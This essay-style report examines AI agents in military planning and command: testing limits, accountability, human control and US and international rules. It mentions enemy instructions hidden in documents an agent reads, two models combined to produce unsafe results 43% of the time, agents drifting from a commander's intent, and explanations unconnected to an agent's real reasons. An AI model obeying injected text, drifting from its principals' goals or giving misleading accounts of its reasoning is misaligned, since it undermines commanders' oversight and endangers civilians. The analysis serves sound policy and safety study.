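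In the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, one agent rejected the crucial idea and another made it work. People could then check the result. In war, the disagreement gate would send such an idea to an officer, who would face the commander's dilemma again, having to decide which agent was right about a plan the officer might not understand.

Hill and Blair could have the other machines criticise a plan instead of inventing their own. That seems a better design, because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. It would keep more of the original plans, but machines that miss the same flaws would still approve the same bad plans.

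The models might also disagree too often for the gate to be much use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models gave widely different foreign-policy advice, and a model's decisions changed when a crisis was reworded or run again. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that models behaved fairly alike in crisis simulations at first, but agreed less in later rounds. So before an army draws conclusions from a disagreement between two models, it needs to know how often each model's own decisions change when the same crisis is reworded or rerun.

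### Testing instead of explaining

People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they had seen it help many patients. An army might likewise trust an AI agent that it had tested thoroughly enough. But an AI agent, unlike aspirin, may change from one use to the next.

Richard and colleagues examined what military testers take for granted. They drew their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. An AI agent weakens each of the eight assumptions they found:

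| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| A few test cases can stand for many similar ones | The agent makes up its own actions. Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack are both "reassignments", but the second could be a disaster |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | It chooses its own sources, and a document it finds may contain an enemy's hidden instructions |
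| The system stays connected to the same tools and databases | It may gain new tools and subagents after the tests |
| Repeated trials vary around a stable pattern | Each step affects the next, so two staffs with the same facts may get very different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone announces a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
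| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities, and a sensible response to new intelligence can look the same as a misreading of the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Subagents for supply, strikes and intelligence may each write a sound plan around a different timetable |
| A person can supervise it | Officers have less time to intervene and a poorer idea of what it will do next |

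They conclude that an army can complete every required test and still have little reason to think the agent will behave the same way in the field. They cite a case in which the behavior of the parts did not predict the behavior of the whole. Two models each complied with a malicious user's requests less than 3% of the time, but a user who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time.

Richard and colleagues think armies can still support narrower claims, provided some immature methods improve. One such claim is that an agent is trustworthy in a particular role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle and test it across that range. Wartime conditions are harder to define in advance, partly because the enemy will try to create ones that the testers left out.

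Testers can judge the steps an agent took as well as its final answer, because a plan may look fine even though the agent used the wrong tool or did something unsafe to reach it. A separate program can enforce certain limits by checking each action before it happens. For example, it could block any strike request for a building without recent images. These checks are probably the most useful of the proposals for a commander, because they work even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning.

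Testers can measure how much an agent's plans vary by running it many times on the same problem from the same starting memory. Later they can give some of the agent's real tasks to a frozen copy of the version they certified. If the agent's plans begin to differ from the copy's by more than the normal variation, the old test results may no longer apply. Richard and colleagues would therefore give test evidence an expiry date and make approval a continuing decision. They don't say how much change should trigger new tests. They also did not assess how to show that human supervision works, which they call the largest gap.

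None of these narrower claims covers whether an original plan will succeed. Tests might show that an agent stays within its limits and usually plans well in a certain kind of operation. But a plan that astonishes the whole staff will probably differ from the cases in those tests, so the tests provide the weakest evidence about the plans that matter most to Hill and Blair's argument.

A commander tempted by such a plan could still follow the artillery's example further. Before the brigade moves, the software could predict events in the first two days, such as which enemy units will move and where. If those predictions fail, the commander would stop. This would test the plan against real events without requiring an explanation of it. But it works only if the brigade can turn back, and the boldest plans often rule that out. Once Grant's army was deep in enemy territory without a supply line,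 retreat would have been dangerous too.

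## Who answers for the decision

If AI proved to make better decisions than humans, the human-centric view could no longer rest on performance, but its moral and legal claims might still hold. For example, an AI system might achieve the same military results as human commanders while killing 100 civilians in a campaign instead of 200, yet nobody could blame, punish or question it.

Whether an army should still insist on officers depends partly on why it holds commanders accountable. If it punishes them to make other commanders more careful, the aim is to save lives, and the system already saves more. Accountability might still help in the long run, for instance by making governments more reluctant to go to war. If accountability matters in itself, because the dead are owed someone who will answer for killing them, then there is still a moral reason to insist on officers, even though 100 more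 people would die.

The system and the officers would not kill all the same people. Perhaps 40 people would die either way, so the system would save 160 and kill 60 who would have lived under human command. The families of those 60 could complain that no person judged these deaths justified. But before the campaign, nobody knows who would be in which group, and the system halves the average risk. Most civilians would presumably choose it, and it is hard to see why an army should overrule them to have someone to blame.

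The moral claim is more convincing when the gain is small or uncertain, as it is today. Shabibi, for example, found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

The law might favour the imaginary system. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined but the United States has not, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they choose their means and methods. An officer who refused a system that halved deaths without any military disadvantage would struggle to show that they had taken those precautions. Giving officers a veto could also lead to more deaths. If their vetoes raised the toll from 100 to 130, 30 more people would die because the army required human approval.

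### The argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in 2007, about weapons that choose their own targets. Applied to command, it goes roughly like this:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone whom others can justly hold responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. When a machine makes the decision, this cannot be its designers or its commander, because they neither made the decision nor could have predicted it.
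3. It cannot be the machine either, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
4. Therefore an army may not let a machine make such decisions.

The law of war supports the argument to some extent, because it addresses people. The protocol's rules on precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No formula defines "excessive", so a court asks what a reasonable, well-informed person in the commander's position would have concluded. Software could estimate how many people would die in the town and how much the bridge would help the division. But if no person had judged whether the bridge was worth those deaths, the court would have no human reasoning to examine.

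*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) gives people three roles: to catch the system's failures, to be accountable and to act as moral agents. In the thought experiment, the system's lower death toll weakens the case for having people catch failures, but not the case for the other two roles.

The premise about designers and commanders is the weakest. A commander who fields a system has decided to use it, and good tests would show roughly how often it goes wrong. Amoroso and colleagues argue similarly about Gaza, saying that an army using a system with an error rate of about 10% accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack. In their view, this makes the state responsible and could make individuals guilty of war crimes.

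That may be too quick, since every way of choosing targets has an error rate and the law does not treat every honest mistake as a crime. The charge is much stronger if the army skipped a feasible check that would have caught the errors. Either way, investigators would have people to question, including those who tested the system, accepted its error rate and decided how long reviewers could spend on each target.

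Sometimes nobody is to blame because nobody did anything wrong. If doctors choose the safer of two treatments and the patient dies of a rare side effect, they have to explain the death but are not guilty of it. A commander who chose the system in the thought experiment would be in much the same position.

States also answer for mistakes without convicting anyone. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. A government could take the same steps after an AI agent's mistake, though it would have to decide whom to dismiss.

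### Why an agent is not like a captain

Commanders already delegate decisions to subordinates and keep the responsibility. A supporter of the agent-based view would be partly right to say that delegating to an agent therefore changes nothing, but an army loses several things when it replaces a captain with software.

If a captain massacres civilians, a court can convict both the captain and a colonel who knew or should have known and did nothing. The doctrine that makes the colonel liable, called command responsibility, requires a crime by the subordinate. Software cannot commit one, because it has no guilty mind. If software took the captain's place, prosecutors would have to prove the colonel's own intent, or perhaps recklessness, and a colonel who trusted certified software in good faith may have had neither. Blame that the captain and colonel would have shared may therefore fall on the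 colonel alone, or on nobody.

Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but so were people who never went to court. An officer with 60 recommended targets an hour could end up in the same position.

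Soldiers, including officers, have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, which protects civilians from bad commanders at every level. Engineers can build refusals into software, but whoever controls the software can remove them. Governments and companies already disagree about who should control it. According to the Arms Control Association, Hegseth ordered in January that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company.

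A court can question a captain. An agent's logs may be more complete than a captain's memory, but they might not show why the agent preferred one plan to another, and the explanation it gives may have little to do with the real cause of its choice.

Naming an officer as responsible for the agent does not solve all these problems, and it may make the officer more likely to defer to the agent. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer takes the blame for overriding the software if the override goes wrong, but can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation. Armies could reduce this incentive by disciplining officers for skipping checks and protecting those who override the software for good reasons.

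Commanders answer for their subordinates' decisions, and agents are similar enough to subordinates that a person can answer for an agent's decision too. But it is fair to blame that person only if they had a real choice about using the agent, knew its record and could limit what it did. Even then, they answer for choosing to rely on it, and that choice may have had little to do with whether a particular farmhouse was worth destroying. A commander can foresee fairly well what software will attack when it defends a ship against missiles for an hour, but not when it is put in charge of a province for a month.

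### When an agent chooses the evidence

Even if a person makes the final decision, an agent may have shaped it beforehand. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that for some agents this leaves human judgement with almost no effect. The paper covers agents built on language models, mainly their use in data fusion, which combines reports from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols into one picture of the battlefield.

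In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Someone would have had to program that goal into older software in advance. The agent can work out for itself what to look for, and notices that three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Four features make this possible, and Davidovic thinks each of them also takes something away from people:

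- **Initiative.** The agent decides which sensors to use, when it is sure enough and when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation.** It decides what its instructions mean, which can include the rule about when to ask.
- **Goals.** It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as things change, so it may drift away from what the commander intended.
- **Memory.** It might rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush. An observer may not be able to tell whether it knew more than they did or made a mistake.

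Davidovic's modest minimum for human control is that human judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies what happened. Approving a strike based on evidence an AI agent has selected would not meet it. Davidovic compares this to a case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's omission best explains the mistake.

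Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. The same argument applies to intelligence analysis that feeds into targeting. Other military AI may be compatible with human control. For instance, Davidovic thinks people can reduce the risks of software that recognises targets for a one-way attack drone. The argument also does not rule out agents that write code, build simulations or check procurement rules.

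Davidovic considers three ways in which people might keep enough control:

| Objection | Davidovic's reply |
|---|---|
| People exercise judgement when they design and test the agent | It remakes its goals and plans afterwards, so their intentions no longer explain the outcome |
| People can monitor it | It does too much for anyone to follow without another AI system, and they would then be judging whether that system works, not whether the truck is a target |
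| A person makes the final decision | The person decides from whatever evidence the agent selected |

These are good arguments against the view that a signature at the end is enough. Bode (2025) adds in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that focusing on this last step distracts from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

But the prosecutor example doesn't fit every agent. A faulty breath-testing device could explain why a court wrongly convicted someone of drunk driving, but such devices haven't removed human judgement from traffic law, because people decide what the device measures, how often to calibrate it and which reading counts as drunk. An agent that matches a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph to the same truck is fairly similar to that device, while one that decides what counts as a sign of hostile intent is more like a police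 officer. Davidovic's conclusion covers both kinds of agent, but the argument is much stronger against the second.

An early human judgement can also explain an outcome. If an army lets an agent propose buildings as targets without recent images, and the agent picks a school, the army's decision is a large part of the explanation. Davidovic would probably answer that this decision is too far from the strike, but admits that how far is "too far" remains one of the most important questions in the debate.

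If Davidovic is even partly right, the popular compromise of a human commander with a staff of agents is hard to defend. Commanders have always relied on evidence that others selected, but those others were people, so human judgement still helped explain the decision. Defenders of human control would therefore have to keep people in intelligence work as well as in command. Annett and Giordano's proposal to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand would help only if the agent preserved that intent. Developments Today's *The debate is shifting from approval points to design architecture* points out that the intent may be ambiguous or contested, and that conditions can change.

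Davidovic wants better testing, some rules in the software that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Where human control cannot work, Davidovic wants policymakers to stop presenting it as a main safeguard, because doing so draws attention away from other safeguards that might work. Davidovic does not call for a ban, because armies are already adopting these agents. That is a reason to doubt that a ban would succeed, but it does not show that the agents are acceptable.

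### What the rules require

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot and, according to an explanation Breaking Defense quoted at the time, it does not prohibit any particular weapon. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

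The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. A program that recommends attacking one bridge instead of another is not a weapon system, even if its advice decides who dies. Several international texts have the same limit:

| Text | What it asks for | Does it cover planning software? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force | No |
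| Draft from UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons (December 2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | No |
| Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons (2025) | Human control over such weapons, with responsibility never passing to machines | Not directly |
| China's working paper for the UN talks (2022) | A ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | No |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position (2021) | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest | No |
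| British defence AI policy (2022) | Clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of control throughout their lives | Yes, in general terms |
| NATO's principles for AI (2021) | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | Yes, in general terms |

China defines an unacceptable weapon narrowly, as one that is lethal, has no human control throughout its operation, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on only such weapons would prevent very little.

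The ICRC proposes more concrete limits. For autonomous weapons that remain legal, it wants to restrict the targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, so that people can supervise them and step in. These limits would help distinguish defending a ship for an hour from running a province for a month.

British and NATO policy covers an AI agent that plans a campaign, but "clear human responsibility" could mean either that an officer weighed every option or that an officer only signed the plan.

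None of this is a treaty on autonomous weapons. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* noted in 2025 that the UN talks, which began in 2014, had struggled to produce concrete results.

### The American revision

The American directive is also changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says AI systems in the field must be steerable and controllable and must preserve clear lines of accountability. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

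CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would close part of the gap, because an agent that builds target lists would then need the same scrutiny as an autonomous drone. The change might not cover an agent that plans a campaign and leaves the choice of targets to others.

The president's memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Congress keeps some oversight. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a law on notifying Congress of waivers under the directive, including the legal reviews.

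In October, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Officers may be answering to their superiors for the Minab school strike, but the families of the dead cannot question them.

### Rules for advice

Nuclear early warning shows why rules about weapons are not enough. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but software could still determine what those people believe. A missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and some officials hope that AI will detect launches sooner and give leaders more time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to check any alarm before acting on it. If the software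 saved four minutes and the check took six, leaders would have two minutes less to decide.

If they skipped the check and the alarm was false, their country might launch nuclear weapons in self-defence against an attack that was not happening. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest mistake can excuse a state, and have discussed the question mostly in connection with cyberattacks. A president who personally gave the order would still have satisfied the 2024 agreement.

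Amoroso and colleagues therefore want to extend human control to software that only gives advice. People would have to be able to judge whether its account of events is true, think through its recommendations, foresee their likely effects and reject the advice. They propose systems that slow users down at the most serious decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that makes officers more sceptical. They would prefer a treaty but, given the state of relations between the major powers, suggest military manuals as the next best option.

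Such a standard would make an existing duty more specific. The law of war covers people who plan attacks as well as those who order them, so a staff officer who passes on an agent's plan for the bridge is still bound by that law, even though the agent is not a weapon. But the law sets no minimum for how much of the planning the officer must do or how well the officer must understand the plan.
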